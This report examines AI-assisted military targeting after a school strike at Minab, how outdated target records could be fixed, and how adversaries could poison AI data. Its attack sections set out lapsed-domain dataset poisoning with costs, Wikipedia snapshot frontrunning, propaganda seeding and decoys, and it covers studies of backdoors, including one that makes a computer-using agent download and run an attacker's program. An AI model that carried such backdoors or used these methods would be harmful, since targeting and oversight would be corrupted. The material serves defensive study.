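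In September Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators saw AI as a factor in the strike, alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike overstates this finding, which concerns how people used Palantir's Maven system. Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It helped staff prepare and check lists of proposed targets in minutes instead of hours. Some Centcom personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

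Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is compatible with the investigators' reported finding, because staff can rely on software for a check that its maker never promised. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people missed. This shows that such a check was feasible after the strike, but doesn't establish that the company had a duty to provide it before.

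CNN's sources describe software that warned about old intelligence, while Bloomberg's describe staff who waited for a warning that never came. Both accounts could be right if the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven, or if commanders saw them and the staff preparing targets did not. Public reporting doesn't settle what happened, so it is unclear whether the remedy is to get warnings to staff who didn't receive them or to make warnings harder for commanders to override.

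Staff cuts removed another possible safeguard. The military keeps no-strike lists of places it should not attack, such as schools and hospitals. A former Pentagon official told TribLIVE that the list was known to be out of date and that work on updating it stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible. Bloomberg reported that Centcom's civilian-protection team shrank from ten people to one and that no civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site. A Centcom spokesman denied that only one person had the job. Lawfare, a national security site, also blames the process for choosing targets and says it does not matter whether AI took part.

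The strongest evidence is that the record was outdated. Several news organisations reported this from officials, and satellite images confirm how the site had changed. The evidence that AI contributed is thinner and comes mainly from one investigation. Speed still matters even if no model selected the school. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster.

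### Dates, owners and links

The United States had made a similar mistake before. In 1999 the CIA used old maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was overstretched. That explanation would also fit much of the later reporting on Minab, so agencies will need staff with time to apply any new rules.

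The simplest rule is to put a last-verified date on every entry. This should be the date of the newest evidence the reviewer examined, rather than the date of the approval. If an officer approved a site in 2025 from a 2019 picture, the entry would be dated 2019. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab site several times without correcting it, and using approval dates would have made the entry look current after each review. The reviewer should also have to state what the building is used for now and which evidence shows it, because a reviewer with a recent picture might check only that the building is still standing.

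Different facts in one entry need separate dates. A building's coordinates can stay valid for decades, while its occupants can change within a week. If the whole entry had a single date, a routine check of the coordinates could make an old claim about who uses the building look recently verified.

Each entry also needs an owner, a named person or office that must accept or reject a proposed correction by a deadline. According to an earlier New York Times report, the Minab analyst told one person that the building looked like a school. If that person had no duty to act, acting on the warning was left to personal initiative. Senator Tim Kaine raised this gap in a letter to Hegseth, asking what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what review must follow (Kaine, 2026). The rules for data stewards described earlier assign general responsibility for data, but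 an office can meet them and still leave an individual query unanswered for years.

Links between systems would carry the analyst's note to that owner. The analyst's tool and MIDB would have to use the same identifier for the site so that software could attach the note to the right entry. The note can appear as an unresolved objection and keep the entry off new target lists until the owner decides. It should not overwrite the entry automatically, because a mistaken analyst could then remove a real missile base from the record.

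The correction then has to reach every copy. A command may have copied the entry into its own target list years earlier, and a planner may have copied the coordinates from that list into a strike plan. Updating MIDB alone would leave both copies wrong. Software can record which systems received each entry, send them the correction and report any that fail to confirm it. If developers had used the old entry to label training images, they would also have to correct the label and retrain the model.

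### Making an expired entry unusable

CNN's account suggests that even a good warning can fail when commanders are in a hurry. It may fail more easily when many entries are old, since staff who see the same alert on hundreds of targets can get used to dismissing it. Once the evidence behind an entry passes a set age, an expiry flag should therefore stop the software from adding the site to a strike list until someone has checked it against newer evidence.

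A serious military objection to a strict block is that war can break out in a place analysts have neglected, and the block could then make thousands of targets unavailable at once. The North Korean update took more than a year, while the attack on Iran hit over 1,000 targets in a day. A commander facing a missile launcher that is about to fire can't wait for a full review, but a newly located launcher doesn't depend on an old database entry. The case for blocking is strongest for fixed buildings, because planners can check them before a war begins and they will usually still be there if a strike is delayed.

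Some exceptions would still be necessary. The software could require a senior officer to enter their name and a written reason for each target, with no option to approve a whole list at once. It could also send the exception to someone outside the officer's command. This would slow the decision a little and leave investigators a record of who accepted the risk.

Agencies can plan the ongoing work more easily in peacetime. Suppose a country's file contains 10,000 sites and a proper check takes three hours. Checking them all would take 30,000 hours, a year's work for about 17 analysts at 1,750 hours each. Checking every site once every five years would need between three and four analysts. An agency could check more often where a building is near homes or a former military site now has a public entrance, and less often at an isolated radar station.

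Software can help choose which entries to check first. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want it to compare the official database with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. Such a comparison might have found the school at Minab. But anyone can propose a change to a public map, including a government that wants its barracks to look like a school, so someone should take a fresh look at the site before changing the record.

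## How an adversary can get false data into the pipeline

No enemy had tampered with the Minab record, but an adversary could try to plant a record just as false. Many ways of doing this don't involve breaking into a classified network. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that it may be enough to leave corrupted material where a future AI system is likely to collect it.

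The person responsible for a dataset needs to know what access each route requires, what it costs, how likely someone is to notice, and whether anyone has used it. Some attacks are demonstrated, meaning they have worked in an experiment or in the field. Adversaries have attempted others, but the effect is disputed. The rest are conjecture. Researchers have measured the cost only for web data, so the other costs below are rough estimates.

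| Route | Access the attacker needs | Cost | Chance that someone notices | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | An ordinary internet connection | About $60 to $1,000 for lapsed web addresses | Low, unless users compare their download with the original | Demonstrated by researchers, with no known hostile use |
| Propaganda written for machines | An ordinary internet connection | Moderate, since it takes a large automated publishing operation | High for the network, lower for one claim in a chatbot's answer | Attempted, with a disputed effect |
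| Decoys and false signals | A place the sensor observes, or a transmitter | Low for a false ship signal, higher for a convincing decoy | Moderate, and higher if other kinds of sensor cover the area | Demonstrated in exercises and in the field |
| Suppliers and labelling contractors | A job, a contract or control of a supplier | Low for one labeller, high for a whole company | Low if the errors are selective | Conjecture for poisoned intelligence data, though hackers have broken into AI suppliers |
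| Insiders | Authorised access to data or training systems | High, since recruiting an agent is slow and risky | Depends on logging and on review by a second person | One confirmed case of sabotage at a company, conjecture for intelligence data |
| Intrusion into a repository | Permission to change stored data | High for a classified network | Depends on whether the owner can detect changes | Conjecture for intelligence data |

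### Lapsed addresses behind a dataset

The maintainers of many of the largest image datasets publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the pictures themselves, because storing and republishing hundreds of millions of pictures would be expensive and could break privacy or copyright law. Each user then downloads their own copy of the pictures from those addresses.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit datasets distributed as lists of image addresses and captions. People lease domain names, and when a lease lapses, anyone can take over the name. The new holder chooses which picture the next user downloads, while the list still supplies the old caption. The paper calls this split-view poisoning because the dataset's maintainer and later users see different things at the same address.

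At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01 percent of the pictures in a dataset such as LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of the newest datasets and about 0.6 percent of one from 2014. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of the domains they link to have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. The makers of COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect it, and on the day they released it, 0.1 percent of its pictures were on domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000.

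The researchers bought some of the lapsed domains and recorded who requested pictures from them, without supplying any. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The replacements made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. An attacker could therefore carry out the whole attack, although the researchers never released any poisoned data.

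The team looked for signs that someone else had taken over domains and replaced the pictures. After such an attack, a domain should have a new owner and different pictures. In the CC3M dataset, for which the team had the original images, one domain fitted this pattern, but its new owner was a speculator who used it to serve advertisements. The team also found no sign of an attack on LAION-400M, but that search was weaker because they had only numerical summaries of the original pictures and checked only a sample of the domains.

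### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Developers who train models on Wikipedia generally use a periodic copy of the site. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a false sentence that is on the page when it is copied stays in that copy permanently. The copying process took nearly a day and went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to be copied before a volunteer removed it. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning.

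Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia in this way. The figure is the share of well-timed edits expected to survive into the copy, so an attacker would have to edit every one of the roughly seven million articles to corrupt 6.5 percent of the encyclopedia. The researchers acknowledge that blocks on abusive users and limits on editing speed would probably prevent this. They made no edits themselves and worked from past records. NSA and its partners repeat the figure in their joint guidance without the researchers' caveats.

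A 6.5% chance of success per edit is more worrying if the attacker has a narrow aim. Someone who made one edit to each of ten articles about the same subject would have about an even chance of getting at least one into the copy (1 − 0.935¹⁰ ≈ 0.49), assuming the edits succeed or fail independently.

Other languages are often easier targets. The researchers repeated the analysis on 35 other editions of Wikipedia and found 22 of them more exposed than the English one. The estimates ranged from about 1 to 25 percent. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do, which matters to an intelligence agency that may want a model to read a language with few other good sources online.

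### What the maintainers have fixed

Six of the affected datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each picture, so software can reject any picture that has changed. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. The lapsed-domain attack no longer works on those six datasets for anyone who uses the check.

Many users may not check the hashes. Two older face datasets already had them, but nearly all the third-party download programs ignored them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing a picture. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would discard more than 60 percent of the pictures still online.

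It is less clear whether Wikipedia's weakness has been fixed. The researchers proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back until trusted volunteers had reviewed recent edits. Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the copying process. In May 2025 NSA and its partners were still recommending both measures. Ordinary web crawls, in which software collects pages in bulk, are harder to protect because there is no approved original to compare them against and no trusted curator to catch a malicious change.

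These datasets can also reach an agency through a commercial model trained on them. Military developers are adopting open datasets and ready-trained models because they often cannot build a system without them, according to *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO.

### The Pravda network

A propagandist may also get material into a model without a lapsed domain, by publishing enough of it on new websites. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, which led researchers to suspect that they exist largely to feed search engines and AI models. Hershkovitz adds that the network's material has reached several language editions of Wikipedia, so developers may collect it again from a more reputable source.

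One Russian disinformation network published more than six million coordinated articles in a year, according to CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth*, which argues that models treat frequent repetition as a sign of credibility. The number of articles does not measure their effect on models.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It reported in March 2025 that about a third of the answers repeated the claims. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure in a study of four chatbots, published later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They found that 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent cited the network's sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The citations appeared mainly on subjects that lacked better sources, which the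 researchers call data voids. They concluded that gaps in reliable information explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

Part of the difference comes from NewsGuard's prompts, some of which assumed that the false claim was true, while others imitated a person who wanted to spread it. Such prompts are a reasonable way to find out how a chatbot can fail, but they produce a higher rate than neutral questions would. Both studies tested commercial chatbots that their makers have since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The explanation is more likely to still apply, because a search can't find reliable articles on a subject if nobody has written any.

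That explanation is not very reassuring for an intelligence agency. Analysts often ask about a minor official, a village near the front or a factory that no foreign journalist has visited. A hostile state could easily be the only publisher on such subjects.

*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted false public datasets and gave research tasks to three AI systems that find and analyse data for themselves. The systems retrieved the planted data in 84 percent of 450 runs, and in about half of the runs they produced the false conclusion without any caveat. In some runs, the system rejected the data because it had not been peer reviewed. In others, the system chose poor search terms and never found it. The attack's success depended partly on whether the search reached the false data, and less on whether the system recognised that something was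 wrong. An attacker may therefore care more about a retrieval system's search rankings than about its training. Planted documents can also carry hidden instructions for the model, which is a separate danger from false facts.

### Decoys and false signals

Deceiving a sensor, as with the wooden aircraft on the airfield, is much older than machine learning. In the 1960s and 1970s, the US Air Force scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos and used computers to process their signals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the project was expensive and at best mildly successful, and the enemy on the ground easily fooled it.

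China's army now trains for the same kind of deception against AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which decoy guns and false troop signatures fooled one side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. That side fired at them and appeared to destroy the other's artillery, but firing gave away its own positions, and it lost more than half of its fire units. The exercise is good evidence that the tactic works in training. It doesn't show how much of the mistake was due to AI, since a good decoy would also deceive a human gunner.

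Chinese companies sell decoys and camouflage designed to fool sensors. One advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with parts that move by remote control. Another sells camouflage that hides a vehicle from cameras, radar and heat sensors. If different kinds of sensor disagree about an object, analysts have a reason to look again. Decoys and camouflage that fool several kinds at once can remove that warning, but they are harder to make convincing.

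An adversary can fake a ship's presence without building anything. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions and cannot reliably verify who sent a message. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but a webcam showed both ships in port at Odesa, the naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News. Far out at sea, there is usually no webcam to expose false tracks.

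False satellite-navigation signals deceive the ship as well as the people tracking it. The ship's receiver calculates the wrong position and its AIS equipment broadcasts it, so a false track does not prove that the crew did anything wrong. In 2017 a captain in the Black Sea found that GPS placed the ship and at least 20 others nearby at an airport.

These deceptions start as live input, but they can end up in training data. Suppose an agency trains a model on a year of ship tracks to recognise unusual voyages. If a navy has spent that year broadcasting false patrols, the model will learn them as normal, and a real patrol along the same route may not trigger an alert.

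### Contractors, insiders and intruders

Labelling contractors have direct access to the material a model learns from, and selective errors are hard to see in an overall accuracy score. Suppose 10,000 labels in a set of one million mark missile launchers. If someone relabelled them all as lorries, overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point, and a set that would have scored 97 percent would still meet a 95 percent standard. A reviewer who checked each type of vehicle separately would find the problem immediately. No public case shows a hostile state doing this to an intelligence agency, so it remains conjecture, although it would need little technical skill.

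Hackers have already broken into companies that supply software to the AI industry. *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill*, a 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a series of attacks that stole private data and installed backdoors that gave hidden access to developers' computers. Google's threat researchers linked one of the largest attacks to North Korea. The newsletter does not report poisoned training data, but someone with access to a developer's computer may also be able to change the files on it.

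An insider is harder to arrange but can do more, such as making the same false change in the training and test images so that testing doesn't reveal it. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), US Army lawyer Aaron Conti considers a compromised engineer the surest way to poison an enemy's AI, but also the most difficult and dangerous. Intelligence services already know how to recruit such people, so the main obstacles are time and the risk to the agent.

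The clearest public case of an insider attack comes from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. The company said the interference had not affected its commercial products. The case shows that a junior employee could disrupt training, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used an insider to plant false data in an intelligence system.

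An outside intruder who gets into a repository can have much the same power. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that once attackers have access, ordinary hacking of a system's AI components is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that academics study. A hacker who can edit a target list directly has little reason to spend months teaching a model to misread images. The difficulty of this route therefore depends mostly on the owner's network security, its control over staff, and how quickly it would detect an unauthorised change.

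### Data corruption as a weapon

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the military use of AI to analyse large amounts of data gives adversaries an opportunity to use data corruption as a strategy. They note that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support military decisions. Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target US bases. As more decisions depend on such systems, an enemy has more to gain from corrupting the data they are trained on or retrieve.

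In May 2025 the Chinese army's newspaper recommended attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time, according to Defense One. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers included polluted data and backdoors among the possible methods of attack. These texts are evidence that the army wants these capabilities, but they don't establish that it has poisoned anyone's training data.

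Conti argues that the United States should do the same and covertly poison rivals' military AI in peacetime, so that the damage is in place before a war. Small changes could build up slowly, or a backdoor could stay inactive until a particular situation arose. He also warns that American systems are vulnerable to poisoning because they rely on open, commercial and foreign data. The Lieber Institute article cites no actual poisoning operation, and its historical comparison is with the sabotage of codes in the Second World War. Another article from the same institute, *Attacking Big Data*, examines whether a hypothetical operation to corrupt China's AI data would break international law.

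In a study from RAND, an American research organisation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable asset from US cameras, radar and signals interception. The study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic papers implied. The attacks required a lot of knowledge about the target system and were hard to carry out in the real world, and cheaper, more ordinary methods often worked better.

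The models were easy to fool. In a computer test on a standard set of small images, the researchers cut a model's accuracy from 73 percent to 8 percent when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18 percent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. The hard part was getting the misleading pattern in front of a real sensor. An enemy who could insert it digitally would already be inside the US network and could do more destructive things.

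These findings don't transfer directly to poisoning, because RAND studied ways to fool a finished model and assumed that its training data was sound. It also left decoys for later research. An attacker can plant pictures on the open web without access to a military network, so one of the main obstacles RAND identified doesn't apply. The argument about cheaper methods still does, because a commander who wants to hide a tank next week will find a camouflage net more useful than a corrupted dataset that an enemy might train on next year.

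The TNO study comes closer to testing the military case. Liezenga and colleagues built a dataset of military and civilian vehicle pictures and poisoned it by adding a visible patch to some of them. The attack is meant to teach a model to associate the patch with an error, which an army could then trigger by attaching a printed copy to a real tank. It had some success, but only when a substantial portion of the data was poisoned, and the researchers question whether it is practical. They also note that thorough testing would expose poisoning that made a model miss a whole class of vehicle. Their dataset was small and lacked variety, and the share of poisoned data an attacker needs differs widely between experiments, so the results are a reason for caution in judging the threat but do not establish a general limit on it.

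Claims that poisoning is already an established weapon need the same caution. Hershkovitz writes that it is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four real-world cases. The first is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. The corruption succeeded, but it was very public, and Microsoft quickly took the chatbot offline. The second is the Pravda network, whose effect on models is disputed. The other two are research studies. Carlini and colleagues altered neither Wikipedia nor any public dataset in theirs, and a 2018 study examined how poisoned data could mislead a model that sets doses of the drug warfarin. Rosen and Anderson-Samways are more careful in *AI Decision Support Systems*, saying that researchers have observed poisoning and hidden behaviours in experiments, and that these could plausibly affect military systems.

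An attacker also has more trouble telling whether poisoning has worked than whether a decoy has drawn fire. Someone who plants false pictures on the web usually can't tell whether the enemy's developers collected them, filtered them out or trained on them, so it would be rash to base a military plan on the result. The pictures could also end up in the attacker's own models or those of an ally.

These problems matter less if the aim is to spread doubt. Conti argues that an enemy who distrusts its targeting software may go back to slower human methods. A false rumour of poisoning might be enough to cause this. An agency that can't check its data would have trouble disproving the rumour, and might shut down a working system.

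Decoys and false signals deserve an agency's attention first, because adversaries already use them and need no access to its networks to do so. Material that a retrieval system collects from the open web comes next, since experiments show that false data can pass straight into an answer. Poisoned training data may be rarer, but the lack of public cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because neither the attacker nor an embarrassed agency would have much reason to announce it. Carlini and colleagues could search CC3M thoroughly for poisoning only because they had the original pictures, and an agency that has kept no originals could not search its own data that way.

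## What poisoned training data does to a model

False training examples harm an agency only if they change what the finished model does. Clean examples can outweigh some kinds of poison but barely affect others, so the amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the kind of error they want to cause.

### How each example affects the result

Training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average error over all the examples:

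L(θ) = (1/n) × [loss₁(θ) + loss₂(θ) + … + lossₙ(θ)]

Here θ (theta) stands for all the model's parameters and n is the number of examples. Each loss measures how far the model's answer on one example is from that example's label, and L(θ) is the average. Software lowers the average in small steps, using a batch of examples each time:

new θ = old θ − η × (average gradient over the batch)

An example's gradient is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss on that example fastest, so the software moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate, η (eta), sets the size of the step. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether a label is true, so a false example influences the parameters in the same way as a genuine one.

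If a share ε (epsilon) of the examples is poisoned, the average becomes a mixture:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(θ) + ε × L_poison(θ)

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) derives how far a small amount of poison moves a model's parameters when the loss varies smoothly. The shift is approximately −ε × H⁻¹ × d, where ε is the poisoned share of the data, d is the difference between the poisoned and clean gradients, and H measures how steeply the clean loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. A tiny share of poison can therefore move a parameter a long way if changing that parameter barely raises the clean loss, but it has little effect if the clean loss rises steeply.

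Suppose an attacker poisons a model that scores how likely a vehicle is to be a missile launcher, using pictures of vehicles with a white stripe across the roof. Part of the score is b × m, where b is a parameter the model learns and m is 1 if the vehicle has the stripe and 0 if it doesn't. No clean picture shows a stripe, so b doesn't affect the model's answer to any of them, and only the poisoned pictures change b during training. In one pass through the data, each poisoned picture changes b once, by an amount that depends on the learning rate and the batch size. Adding a million clean pictures makes training longer but doesn't change that amount.

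In this simple model, the attack depends on the number of poisoned pictures, not their percentage. A real model uses the same parameters for many purposes, so clean examples can partly undo the change caused by the poisoned ones.

### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

General degradation makes a model worse at everything. If someone put random labels on a collection of vehicle pictures, the model would miss more vehicles of every type. Clean examples counteract this kind of poison, so the damage depends on what share of the data is poisoned. Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text and found that the damage grew roughly as a power of that share. Their smooth theory gives an exponent of two, so one tenth of the poison would do one hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length,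 so there is no fixed conversion from poison to damage. An attacker who noticeably degrades a model also risks having testers reject it.

A targeted error affects one chosen thing. A model might identify every aircraft correctly except a new bomber, which it labels as a transport plane. Carlini and colleagues carried out this type of attack in an experiment, replacing 1,000 pictures to make a model misidentify one image. In the bomber example, the relevant clean examples are the correctly labeled pictures of the bomber, which may be few. Fifty false labels should matter much more beside 60 correct ones than beside 60,000, whatever the size of the whole dataset.

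A backdoor produces an error only when a trigger is present. A model might reliably recognise a type of launcher but label it a lorry if the crew paints a certain marking on the roof. Test pictures without the marking won't reveal the fault. Clean training data does less to counteract this kind of poisoning than any other.

### The 250-document experiments

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it, so larger models, which train on more data, seemed harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

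The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model normally received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

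Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They considered a rise of 50 enough to show that the backdoor worked.

One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create a working backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. With 250, the backdoor raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The attack was about equally effective on the smallest model and the 13-billion-parameter model, even though the larger one was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, equal to 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's clean training text and 0.00016 percent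 of the largest model's.

The researchers then resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters from a point partway through its original training. This time the trigger made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because training then included fewer steps on poisoned data.

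Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The team also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The team's fitted formulas imply that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by only about three to five poisoned examples, although other formulas might fit as well.

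The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is constant only while other settings stay the same. In one GPT-3.5 test, changing the learning rate raised it from 20 to 90. Timing also mattered, because when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

The paper leaves open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, and whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. In the team's small-scale test, teaching the 6.9-billion-parameter model to answer German questions in English nearly eliminated the backdoor. The test favoured the defender, who knew which behaviour to train away. Anthropic's summary limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026)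 is less careful and presents dependence on the number of samples as a general property of poisoning.

### Count against percentage

The two ways of measuring the threat give very different results as a dataset grows. The table compares a fixed requirement of 250 poisoned items with a requirement of 0.001 percent of the dataset.

| Items in the dataset | 250 items as a share | Items needed if the threat required 0.001 percent |
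|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5 percent | Less than one |
| 10 million | 0.0025 percent | 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.000025 percent | 10,000 |

A requirement of 0.001% of the dataset equals a requirement of 250 poisoned documents when the dataset has 25 million documents. In a larger dataset, an agency that relies on the percentage will overestimate the attacker's work. With a billion documents, it would expect an attacker to need 10,000 poisoned ones when 250 might be enough. In a smaller dataset, it will overestimate the danger. With 10 million documents, it would expect 100 poisoned ones to be enough, but that number failed in the gibberish experiments.

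A quality target expressed as a percentage has the same weakness. A billion-document collection that was 99.999 percent clean could still contain 10,000 poisoned documents, 40 times the number used in the successful attacks. Meeting the target would be little evidence that the collection was safe from a backdoor, though it would still be useful against general degradation.

The table shows shares of documents, while Souly and colleagues report shares of tokens. The two differ when poisoned documents are longer or shorter than the rest, so the paper's 0.00016 percent can't go directly into the table.

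Later work shows that the number of poisoned examples needed depends partly on the amount of clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned small models to answer a person named Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the effect appeared in Qwen3-8B at 500 poisoned examples but not at 400. Adding more clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned examples once a typical batch contained fewer than one of them. With 1,500 poisoned examples, however, the backdoor survived in a dataset with 400,000 clean ones, and its highest success rate stayed between 42 and 62 percent throughout. Adding clean data sometimes strengthened the effect, which complicates dilution as a defence.

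### A backdoor that runs a harmful command

A model that writes gibberish or German would embarrass an agency but might do little lasting damage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also worked on the 250-document study, tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent download a program from an attacker's address and run it.

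The trigger in the main test was a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so an attacker wouldn't have to plant the trigger once the agent was in use. For an intelligence agency, the equivalent might be a programme name that staff routinely use in folder names.

The poison made up 0.1 percent of the training text. After all the clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test requests. The figure was 51.9 percent for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 percent for the one with 0.6 billion. These rates would be lower with only one attempt per request, but allowing 32 suits an agent that meets the trigger many times a day.

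The backdoor was hard to notice in ordinary use. The poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of clean requests, and the largest scored 58.5 percent on general ability tests, against 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned version. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* similarly reports that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical examples scored about the same on benchmarks as clean versions.

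Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, produced the 92.7 percent result, while sample conversations in which an assistant carried out the command produced only 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model the rule as a fact, which survived later training that changed how the model held conversations.

This attack needed far more material than the gibberish one. At 0.1 percent, the poison amounted to about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut it to 2,500 and used a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4 percent of requests, compared with 20 percent in a comparable run with 500,000 documents and the same trigger. The 1.4 percent figure comes from a single training run, and another run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8 percent, so chance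 affected these low results. They show that a trace of the backdoor can survive, but not that a few thousand documents are enough for a reliable attack.

Hu and colleagues also gave every model the same amount of text, so they didn't test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents still works as the dataset grows. Their results suggest that larger models are easier to poison when the dataset stays the same size. For initial training, the evidence that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough still comes from attacks that make a model produce gibberish or switch languages. For fine-tuning, the evidence covers one plainly harmful behaviour, obeying dangerous requests.

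### False medical text

An enemy may want a model to state something false to everyone, without needing a trigger. The nearest published test is a study of medical misinformation by Alber, Yang and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, according to NYU Langone. The researchers planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to a summary by the US health agency AHRQ (PSNet, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025).

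Researchers quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describe replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 false articles, which they generated for $5, and harmful content increased by 4.8 percent. The 4.8 percent is a change, so it doesn't show what share of the model's answers were harmful.

The study is sometimes mentioned together with the 250-document result, but it tested a different kind of attack. A false article about vaccines competes with all the accurate text on vaccines in the same dataset, so an attacker's chances should depend on how much correct material exists about the chosen subject. Vaccines are well documented, but a few hundred false pages about a little-known shipyard might face almost no competition, for the same reason propaganda does best where reliable sources are scarce. Nobody appears to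 have measured how much false text an attack on such an obscure subject would take.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who knew what to look for could have spotted the poison in these experiments. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a careful reader would find nothing wrong. The team published a fuller account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

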